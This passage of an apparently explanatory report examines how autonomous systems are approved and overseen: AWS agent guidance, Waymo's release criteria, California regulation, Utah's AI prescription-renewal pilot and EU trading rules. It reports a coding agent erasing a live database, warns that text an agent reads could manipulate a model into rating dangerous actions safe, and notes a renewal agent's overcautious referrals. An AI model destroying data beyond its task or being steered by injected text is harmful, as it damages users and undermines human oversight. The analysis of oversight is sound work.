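In AWS's guidance for customers, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* requires explicit human approval for any irreversible action, enforced by software before the agent can act. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists data deletion among the operations that need stricter approval, and warns against standing permissions that cover every operation of a given type. It also recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model for the final risk rating, because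 text the agent reads could manipulate a model into rating a dangerous action as safe. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the request goes to the engineer already using it, so it does not involve a second person.

The same weakness can affect a single developer. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as a duplicate and erase a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He said he had removed his own safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

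Human review has limits too. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Nolan notes that, according to CNBC and the Financial Times, an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". On Amazon's account, the bad advice reached the live system through a person who failed to catch it. Amazon also said its systems had let the mistake have a broader impact than they should have, so a tighter limit on how much one engineer's change could affect would have reduced the damage, whether the mistake began with a person or an AI.

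## How Waymo approves a new version of its self-driving software

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US metropolitan areas with no human driver on board. A car can ask a remote worker to help interpret an unusual scene, but the software does the driving. A second engineer might have stopped Kiro from deleting a live system, but nobody can approve each steering decision a driverless car makes. Waymo therefore has to settle most safety questions before a new version goes live, and it has published an unusually detailed account of how it does so.

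*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo's reviewers apply to each candidate version. The title is the car industry's usual definition of safety, which allows some risk if it is acceptable. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to new service areas, new vehicle models and software updates that affect safety. Favarò, Schnelle and their colleagues all work for Waymo, so their paper describes how the company means its reviews to work, which may differ from practice.

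### The twelve criteria

Six criteria concern how the car drives, five concern whether engineers have found and dealt with hazards, and one concerns the period after release.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well the software avoids crashes when another road user creates the danger |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, at each level of severity |
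| Driving | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stuck where it shouldn't |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of compliance on real or simulated roads |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High-severity assessment | Performance where a crash could badly injure someone, and how often engineers still discover new situations of this kind |
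| Hazards | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed possible faults and misuse, and reduced the risks that exceed their targets |
| Hazards | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Hazards | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Hazards | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
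| Hazards | Risk management | Whether each remaining risk above "very low" has had a review and is on schedule for a fix |
| After release | Field safety | Whether staff watch the live fleet for new dangers and can suspend the service |

Several of the hazard criteria measure completed work as well as results. For example, reviewers can track the percentage of planned safety analyses that engineers have finished. Even when all of them are finished, the analyses can still overlook a danger, so reviewers also judge how broad and deep they are.

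### Collision avoidance, crash rates and improper stops

The collision avoidance test compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the hazard. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". In one scenario, for example, an oncoming car turns left across the robotaxi's path. Engineers estimate whether the software would crash and how likely an injury would be, then do the same for the model driver. The software gets a positive mark if it does better, a negative one if worse, and a neutral one if they match. Engineers combine the marks within groups of similar scenarios, and each group has its own minimum passing score, so good results with turning cars cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians.

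Results can still offset each other within a group. In 200 scenarios, the software might avoid 12 crashes that the model driver has, but crash in 5 that the model driver avoids. A simple count puts the software 7 ahead, even though a careful person would have prevented those five crashes. The result also depends on the model's reaction time. At 40 miles an hour, a driver who reacts a quarter of a second later travels about 4.5 metres further before braking, so a slightly slower model would be noticeably easier to beat.

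An attentive driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo does not use the stricter standard for crash rates because, it explains, nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crashes per mile.

Waymo compares the new version's predicted collision risk with rates for human drivers in general. Engineers predict its crash rate at each level of severity using crashes and near misses from road tests and past service, along with simulations of how such events could have gone differently. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the difference from human drivers, whether the new version is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

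A threshold based on local human driving is stricter in some cities than in others. In Waymo's public comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. A software version with three injury crashes per million miles in each city would have fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but more than those in Phoenix.

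A car that stopped whenever it was unsure might rarely crash but block the road. The criterion for impeded progress therefore sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and strandings, in which someone has to retrieve the car. Reviewers look separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips the car cannot finish, and the crashes these might cause.

A monthly rate of stops doesn't show whether the cars stopped at the same time. Five hundred cars that each stop once in a month are a nuisance if they stop on different streets and days, but they can block a city's buses and ambulances if they all stop during the same power cut. The operator of San Diego's buses and trolleys raised a similar concern in 2026, citing a power outage in San Francisco the previous December.

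### Why there is no total score

Favarò and colleagues do not combine the criteria into one number, because they think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources. A stranded car, a security flaw and a collision with a cyclist have no common unit. If a company invented weights for them, a gain on one could hide a serious problem with another.

Reviewers base their judgement on all the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, though some may carry more weight. Staff often use a new or revised criterion only as background information until they have enough confidence in the method. Favarò and colleagues add that a single failing indicator seldom amounts to an unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

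Experts use their knowledge of the subject to choose the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation. After the tests, they read accounts of individual events as well as the rates, because a low rate of traffic violations, for example, could be mostly cars that stopped slightly past a line or mostly cars that ran red lights.

Lonkar's rule requires an update to meet every condition, which leaves less room for argument than Waymo's process. Waymo's targets are fixed in advance, but its reviewers can decide afterwards how much a missed target matters given the rest of the evidence. This is useful if the target turns out to measure the wrong thing, but risky when the company is eager to launch.

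### Who reviews and who approves

Approval involves three levels of responsibility, all inside Waymo. A specialist runs each evaluation method, recommends its targets and writes a report on each candidate version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes, and later decides whether to release the version.

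The person who measures performance therefore also proposes the pass mark. This makes some sense, since that person knows best what the measurement means, and two higher levels can change the proposal. A team of safety specialists documents and challenges the whole process, and another reviewer checks that team's work for bias. Both are independent of the people who run the tests but are still part of Waymo, and nobody outside the company has to agree to the pass mark.

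Favarò and colleagues explain how risks reach senior staff more clearly than they explain how disagreements do. If a risk remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, it becomes an "escalated issue", which needs review, approval and a fix by a deadline. A method's owner can object to a release when presenting the report to the committee and the board, and senior leaders can question technical experts directly. The paper doesn't describe a formal appeal for an owner whom the committee overrules.

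The board that approves the software also decides how to release it. It can leave out a new capability such as driving in denser fog, release the software to the fleet in phases, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles among cities. A cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If reviewers predict 0.8 injury crashes per million miles but the true rate is 1.6, a fleet limited to 500,000 miles would average 0.8 injury crashes, compared with 6.4 for a fleet that drove four million miles. During the rollout, staff compare the results with the predictions behind the approval.

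### Targets that outsiders cannot see

The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which metrics to use. They cite other publications that explain how Waymo sets targets for some of its methods.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot check the pass mark. A "minimum passing score" against the model driver could be demanding or lenient, and nobody outside Waymo could tell if the board had lowered it since the last release. Waymo's argument accounts for the lack of a common industry minimum, but the company could still publish its current targets. It might reasonably worry that other companies would copy its numbers without the test scenarios that give them meaning, but it could publish a description of the scenarios too.

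Federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can examine how Waymo's cars perform after a software release. They can't tell from these reports how narrowly the software passed Waymo's approval process.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a company would have to drive its autonomous cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they had no higher death rate. This figure follows from the earlier formula for clean trials, counting each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to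 cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It drives millions more each week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo reports fatal crashes together with serious injuries, not separately, and considers its mileage still too small for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The national death rate is also a rough comparison for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets.

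The total is also limited as evidence for approving a release, because it combines miles driven by many versions of the software. A new version starts with no miles, and even at four million a week, Waymo would need more than a year to drive 275 million with it. The public would bear the risk in the meantime. The twelve criteria therefore rely heavily on simulation and on data from earlier versions.

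Less severe harm is common enough to measure much sooner. Using Waymo's human rate for crashes with a serious injury or death, 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million clean miles would be enough to show that a system was no worse. For crashes with any injury, it would take less than a million. Waymo's actual results are well below the human rates:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
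|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

These are Waymo's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to police, an adjustment that favours the company. Without it, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

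An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports this. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind at a 91% lower rate and were hit from behind at a 40% lower rate. The second reduction is unsurprisingly smaller, since the driver behind has more control over that kind of crash.

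Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right, because a fleet can have as many minor crashes as human drivers and injure far fewer people. An approver who required the cars to be "safer than human drivers" in Austin would have to specify which kind of crash counts.

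IIHS also argues that inconsistent data make such comparisons difficult across the country. Its researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Results after release are most of what outsiders can check now, and checking them will get harder without better data.

### What California approves

California's regulators decide where Waymo may drive and whether it may carry paying passengers. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit for driverless cars if it is satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. A company must apply again before expanding its area. The Commission then reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how riders find the right car, reach support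 staff or deal with a hostile person outside.

Waymo's paid driverless service has grown through four rounds of approval.

| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application of December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
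| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 2025 | August 2026 |

San Diego's transit operator and its taxi committee protested against the latest expansion. The operator was concerned about stalled cars and wanted local governments to have a say. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission could decide only whether the safety plan met existing requirements, so they rejected the protests and left driving safety to the DMV and local control to a separate rule-making process. A city can therefore object to the risk from Waymo's cars on its streets, but it has no power over the threshold.

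The California DMV adopted stricter rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial use. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

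Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. Driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone would rule out only rates above about 60 injury crashes per million miles, or 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Under California's rules, the company makes its own argument and the DMV judges it. The state could set more of the detailed terms itself, as Utah did for an AI agent that renews prescriptions.

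The new rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. The DMV can therefore respond to a problem on one kind of road without shutting down the whole service.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo introduced freeway trips in stages, starting with some riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Human Progress' *Waymo takes riders further safely with freeways*. Favarò and colleagues describe extra reviews for changes such as adding freeways, to check that the company can support the new service and manage incidents.

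In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway trips after its cars drove into closed construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed ramp-closed signs. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed freeway trips later in the year. A recall of this kind can be a software update that doesn't require owners to return anything.

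On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier restrictions and fixes had not prevented the new incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

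Waymo then paused freeway trips in other states too. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and continued its service on ordinary streets. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo also filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles.

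Waymo's crash record would not have revealed this problem, because the company reported no collisions or injuries in connection with the closed lanes. Its public comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The criterion for rules of the road is better suited to catching such errors, if its targets cover closed lanes specifically.

Waymo's policy requires a software update that affects safety to go through the same review as any other major change. If the first repair went through that review, reviewers approved a version that still could not reliably recognise a closed lane, as the incidents in November showed. Construction crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many different ways, so a repair that works in every recorded incident can still fail at a new site.

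Waymo may have had a similar problem with school buses. In November 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began examining whether an earlier update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But Waymo's fleet has been growing, so its cars encounter more buses. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per stopped bus before and after it.

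The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. Potter doesn't give a figure for "reliably" or a date for the decision. If the DMV required evidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would have to show that its cars handled 2,995 varied closures without a mistake. It could test some of these on real freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, but would probably have to simulate many of the rest.

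## How Utah set the terms for an AI agent that renews prescriptions

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the developer of an AI agent that renews prescriptions, sets which drugs the agent may renew, how many patients' renewals physicians must check, and when they must check them. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title.

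Doctronic drafted the safety protocol, clinicians whom the state consulted suggested changes, and the agreement makes the protocol binding. The company therefore proposed many of its own terms, much as Waymo's specialists propose their own targets, but in Utah someone outside the company had to accept them.

### What the agent may do

A patient with high blood pressure who has run out of refills can ask the agent for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. The agent then asks the patient whether the drug still works and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If the case is complex or the information conflicts,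 it passes the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also request one. The agent is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion doesn't cover every drug for which laboratory tests are relevant. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the list, although the memorandum identifies a kidney test as relevant to renewing it.

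State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescription renewals, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed prescribing as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records, and agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals.

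Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the agent approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
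| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

The agreement counts "the first 250 patients processed through the system" without dividing them by drug, and the health law scholar Michelle Mello reads it that way in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Some accounts instead describe the 250 as renewals in each class of drugs. For Phase 2, the agreement requires physicians to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases.

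The agreement calls its measures "benchmarks" but sets only a number of cases, with no pass mark for any measure. On the written terms alone, an agent that physicians agreed with only 60% of the time could move to Phase 2 after its 250th patient. The measures are also weak on safety. For example, a careless agent could have as high an approval rate as a good one.

In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* described a stricter condition, which requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase 1 before Phase 2 begins. The response gave no number for that either, so Doctronic cannot know in advance what would be enough, and outsiders cannot check the decision afterwards.

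The agreement also does not name anyone to approve the move from one phase to the next. In practice, the decision seems to lie with the Office. It can impose further safeguards, its director can amend the protocol in writing after consulting the Division, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The Office can use these powers to hold the agent in Phase 1, but the agreement does not require it to. According to ABC News, a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program.

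Counting cases is useful because it fixes the amount of evidence beforehand, so a company cannot ask for release after 40 good results. But the count should be paired with a required score. The sample is also small, with 250 patients for 192 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, about 52 drugs would never come up in Phase 1. The number would probably be higher in practice because real requests cluster on common drugs. The agent could renew those missing drugs in Phase 2 before any physician had checked how it handles them.

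The count also doesn't restart when Doctronic changes the agent, although the company's protocol calls for regular updates and retraining on clinical results. Lonkar's rule, by contrast, requires developers to freeze an agent before its test. Mello warns of a similar danger, which she calls "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once users have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

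### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the request was unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the agent's renewal recommendations.

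The agent referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. In total, the agent and the first physician disagreed on about 15% of all requests.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in the phase meant for the first 250 patients, so 250 cases is a reasonable illustration. The agent would have recommended renewal in 180 of them. The first physician would have accepted about 164 of those recommendations and questioned 16, and about five would have ended without either physician's approval. With a sample of that size, the margin of error around the first physician's 91% acceptance rate would run from about 86% to 94%.

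If the Office had required 95% agreement, the agent would have failed on the first physician's verdict and passed on the combined one. Supporters of the pilot could have argued for the combined figure and critics for the first physician's, each with some justification. The Office therefore needs to choose the measure as well as the threshold before it sees more results.

The combined figure is also biased in the agent's favor. Only the questioned cases went to a second physician, so the second review could turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. If second physicians had also read the accepted renewals and questioned 6% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the agent's recommendations. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, the Office reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each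 other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but the comparison would be more convincing if two physicians had independently judged the same random sample without seeing the agent's answer.

### From 99.2% to 91%

Doctronic's proposal cited a much higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company shared this result with regulators, and it helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

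The two figures measure different things. The study compared treatment plans for patients who mostly had a new complaint, while the pilot concerns whether a patient should stay on a drug, perhaps for years. "Matched" was also a fairly lenient standard. The agent's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 81% of the visits, so in about 90 visits their plans counted as the same even though they disagreed about the most likely illness. Such disagreement can be harmless, since different illnesses often call for the same treatment, but counting those visits as matches makes 99.2% easier to reach.

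The disagreement rate was still about eleven times higher in the pilot, at 9% instead of 0.8%. A regulator that had relied on the study to set expectations for renewals would have been badly wrong because the visits did not represent the work the agent would do, which is the problem Kaur describes with test inputs. The Office avoided most of the consequences by having physicians check every renewal first.

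### What 250 clean cases can show

By the earlier formula for clean trials, 250 cases without a serious error rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%. At a hypothetical 10,000 renewals a month, that rate would mean 120 serious errors a month. Another 1,000 clean cases in Phase 2 would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 24 serious errors a month, but physicians would review those cases only after patients had their prescriptions.

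Repeat renewals by the same patient weaken the evidence a little further because they are not independent trials, just as repeated tests at one radio site are not. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. But in Phase 1 a physician checks the agent's recommendations before they reach the pharmacy, so this result reflects the agent and the physician together. There would also be no incidents to report if the agent made dangerous recommendations and physicians stopped them all.

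The disagreements give more information about how the agent performs on its own. Doctronic rated the risk of each one on a published medical scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate". Such ratings could be used to set a threshold, such as no disagreement rated serious in 299 renewals, which would rule out a rate above 1%. Someone other than Doctronic would have to do the rating.

Phase 3 would be much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the agent handles 10,000 a month. Ten patients a month would get a seriously wrong prescription, and a 5% sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. A 10% sample would have about a 63% chance. The Office could use the sample to detect a general decline in the agent's performance, but it would need pharmacists, patients and hospitals to report the errors the sample missed.

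### Who does the measuring

Doctronic's own physicians review the agent's decisions. They have their own professional duties, and their 9% objection rate suggests they were reading the cases. But the company chooses them, and it benefits when they agree with the agent.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the Office that physicians under pressure to work quickly may start to rubber-stamp the agent's recommendations. It also objected that evidence for such systems often comes from the companies that make them. The Office has since started an independent evaluation and a check of the data that Doctronic reports, but does not appear to have published the results. Earlier, an outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses, but the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

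Independent reviewers could correct for lenient marking, but they would miss other errors if they saw only what the physicians saw, which was the information the agent had collected. If a patient had developed kidney disease but didn't mention it, and the agent never asked, the agent, the company's physician and an outside reviewer would all approve the renewal. To find such errors, reviewers would have to call a random sample of patients or compare the agent's notes with those patients' full medical records.

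The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, told the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. The College wants studies of whether the agent misses significant problems or contributes to medication errors, and it opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them. Yesil (2026) writes in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that patients can still come to harm over time even when agreement shows that the agent followed the protocol.

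The state had little evidence on outcomes by the spring. It planned to measure most benefits in later phases, once it knew more about safety. Doctronic has to report harm from a renewal only if it is harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. Comparing hospital and pharmacy records for the agent's patients with those for similar patients of ordinary clinics would give better evidence, though measuring rare harms would take many more than 250 patients.

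### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after the agent had gone live. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and whether the drug still works.

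Officials refused the next day, saying that physicians were already checking every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That answers the board's objection about supervision for Phase 1, but not for the later phases. The state invited the board to examine the agent's results and has since formed a working group with it, but the board still has no vote on when the next phase begins.

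In its May memorandum, the Office defended the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve refill requests in batches, with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed, so delay also does harm.

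This is the same choice Waymo faced between an attentive driver and an average one. Waymo has crash rates for human drivers, but the Office acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. The Office could create a baseline by sending reviewers a mix of renewals from the agent and from ordinary clinics, without saying which were which.

The Office also concedes a weakness in its comparison, which is that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril but the agent can't. Missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

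### How the terms changed

The Office considered requiring access to a patient's medical record, or a free telehealth visit, for renewal. It decided against this partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them might lose access to the service. It recommended instead that the agent offer both options and record the reason when a patient declines.

The Office was stricter about certain drugs. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, it called for the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before each refill, patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding, recent declines in nervous function, new medicines and planned procedures. Any warning sign would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file.

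The Office also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah later listed the removal of one drug and clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

Flecainide had passed both the company's and the state's reviews before launch. A count of 250 patients would probably not have exposed the problem either, because few would have been taking the drug. Clinicians found the problem by reading the list, which they could have done before the agent went live if the state had asked them.

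### Status in late 2026

Seven months into the pilot, the agent was still in Phase 1, Fierce Healthcare reported. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News. Adam Oskowitz, its co-chief executive, has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. On making the agent less cautious, the Office wrote, "we aren't rushing to see that happen", according to TechTarget. A retuned agent would need new evidence, because one that refers fewer patients to physicians may also approve more renewals that it shouldn't.

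On October 12, Yesil still relied on the five-month results and reported no new phase. The agreement's initial 12 months ended on October 24. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 more months, but neither the company nor the state appears to have announced an extension or a move to Phase 2. The Office has asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots, which would let board members comment on the terms before those agents interact with patients.

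## How European law makes firms fix limits before an algorithm is used

Utah's terms bind one company, but two European Union laws make every firm within their scope fix limits or thresholds before it uses an algorithm. The first covers automated trading and has applied since January 2018. The second is the AI Act, whose rules on high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027.

### What a trading firm does before an algorithm goes live

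A trading algorithm can decide what to buy or sell, at what price and when, and send thousands of orders before anyone reacts. The EU regulates firms that use such software through Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the European Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016). It applies before a firm deploys an algorithm and again before any substantial update.

The firm must set out in advance how it will test the algorithm. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm runs them in an environment separate from its live trading. A vendor or trading venue may supply that environment, but the firm stays responsible for the testing.

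The firm also runs a conformance test with each trading venue, such as a stock exchange, to check that the algorithm works properly with the software that matches buyers and sellers and processes the venue's data correctly. An algorithm can pass this test and still trade badly. A similar test for the radio agent would check that it reads a supplier's counters correctly and that its tilt commands arrive as sent, but not whether the tilts were good choices.

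A person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment. The firm records each material change to the software, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. The regulation separates trading desks from risk control and compliance, but it doesn't specify which side the approver must come from. Algorithms that only suggest trades for a person to carry out by hand are exempt from the testing.

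### A gate and a limited start

Authorisation does not entitle the algorithm to trade freely. Under Article 8, the firm must also set limits before deployment on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions its strategy may build up
- the number of venues to which it sends orders

The European Commission wants these limits to be "cautious" and the firm to watch the algorithm more closely while it checks that the algorithm performs as expected in the real market. This applies even if the algorithm has already worked well at another venue. The regulation therefore requires both a release gate and a limited start.

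In an invented example, a firm lets a new algorithm trade shares in five companies on one exchange, with orders of at most €10,000 and total holdings of at most €200,000. If the algorithm buys up to its limit and the shares fall by 10%, the firm loses €20,000, however many orders the algorithm tried to send. A canary release that limited only the algorithm's share of the firm's orders would not cap this loss, because one order could be enormous.

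Article 8 doesn't specify how long the limits should last or what results would justify raising them, so a firm could set cautious limits and lift them the next day. A firm that wants a threshold for moving to the next stage has to set one itself.

Other controls are permanent. Software must block orders outside set limits on price and size, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Every year its risk managers must write a report on its algorithms and controls, and senior management must approve the report.

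### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

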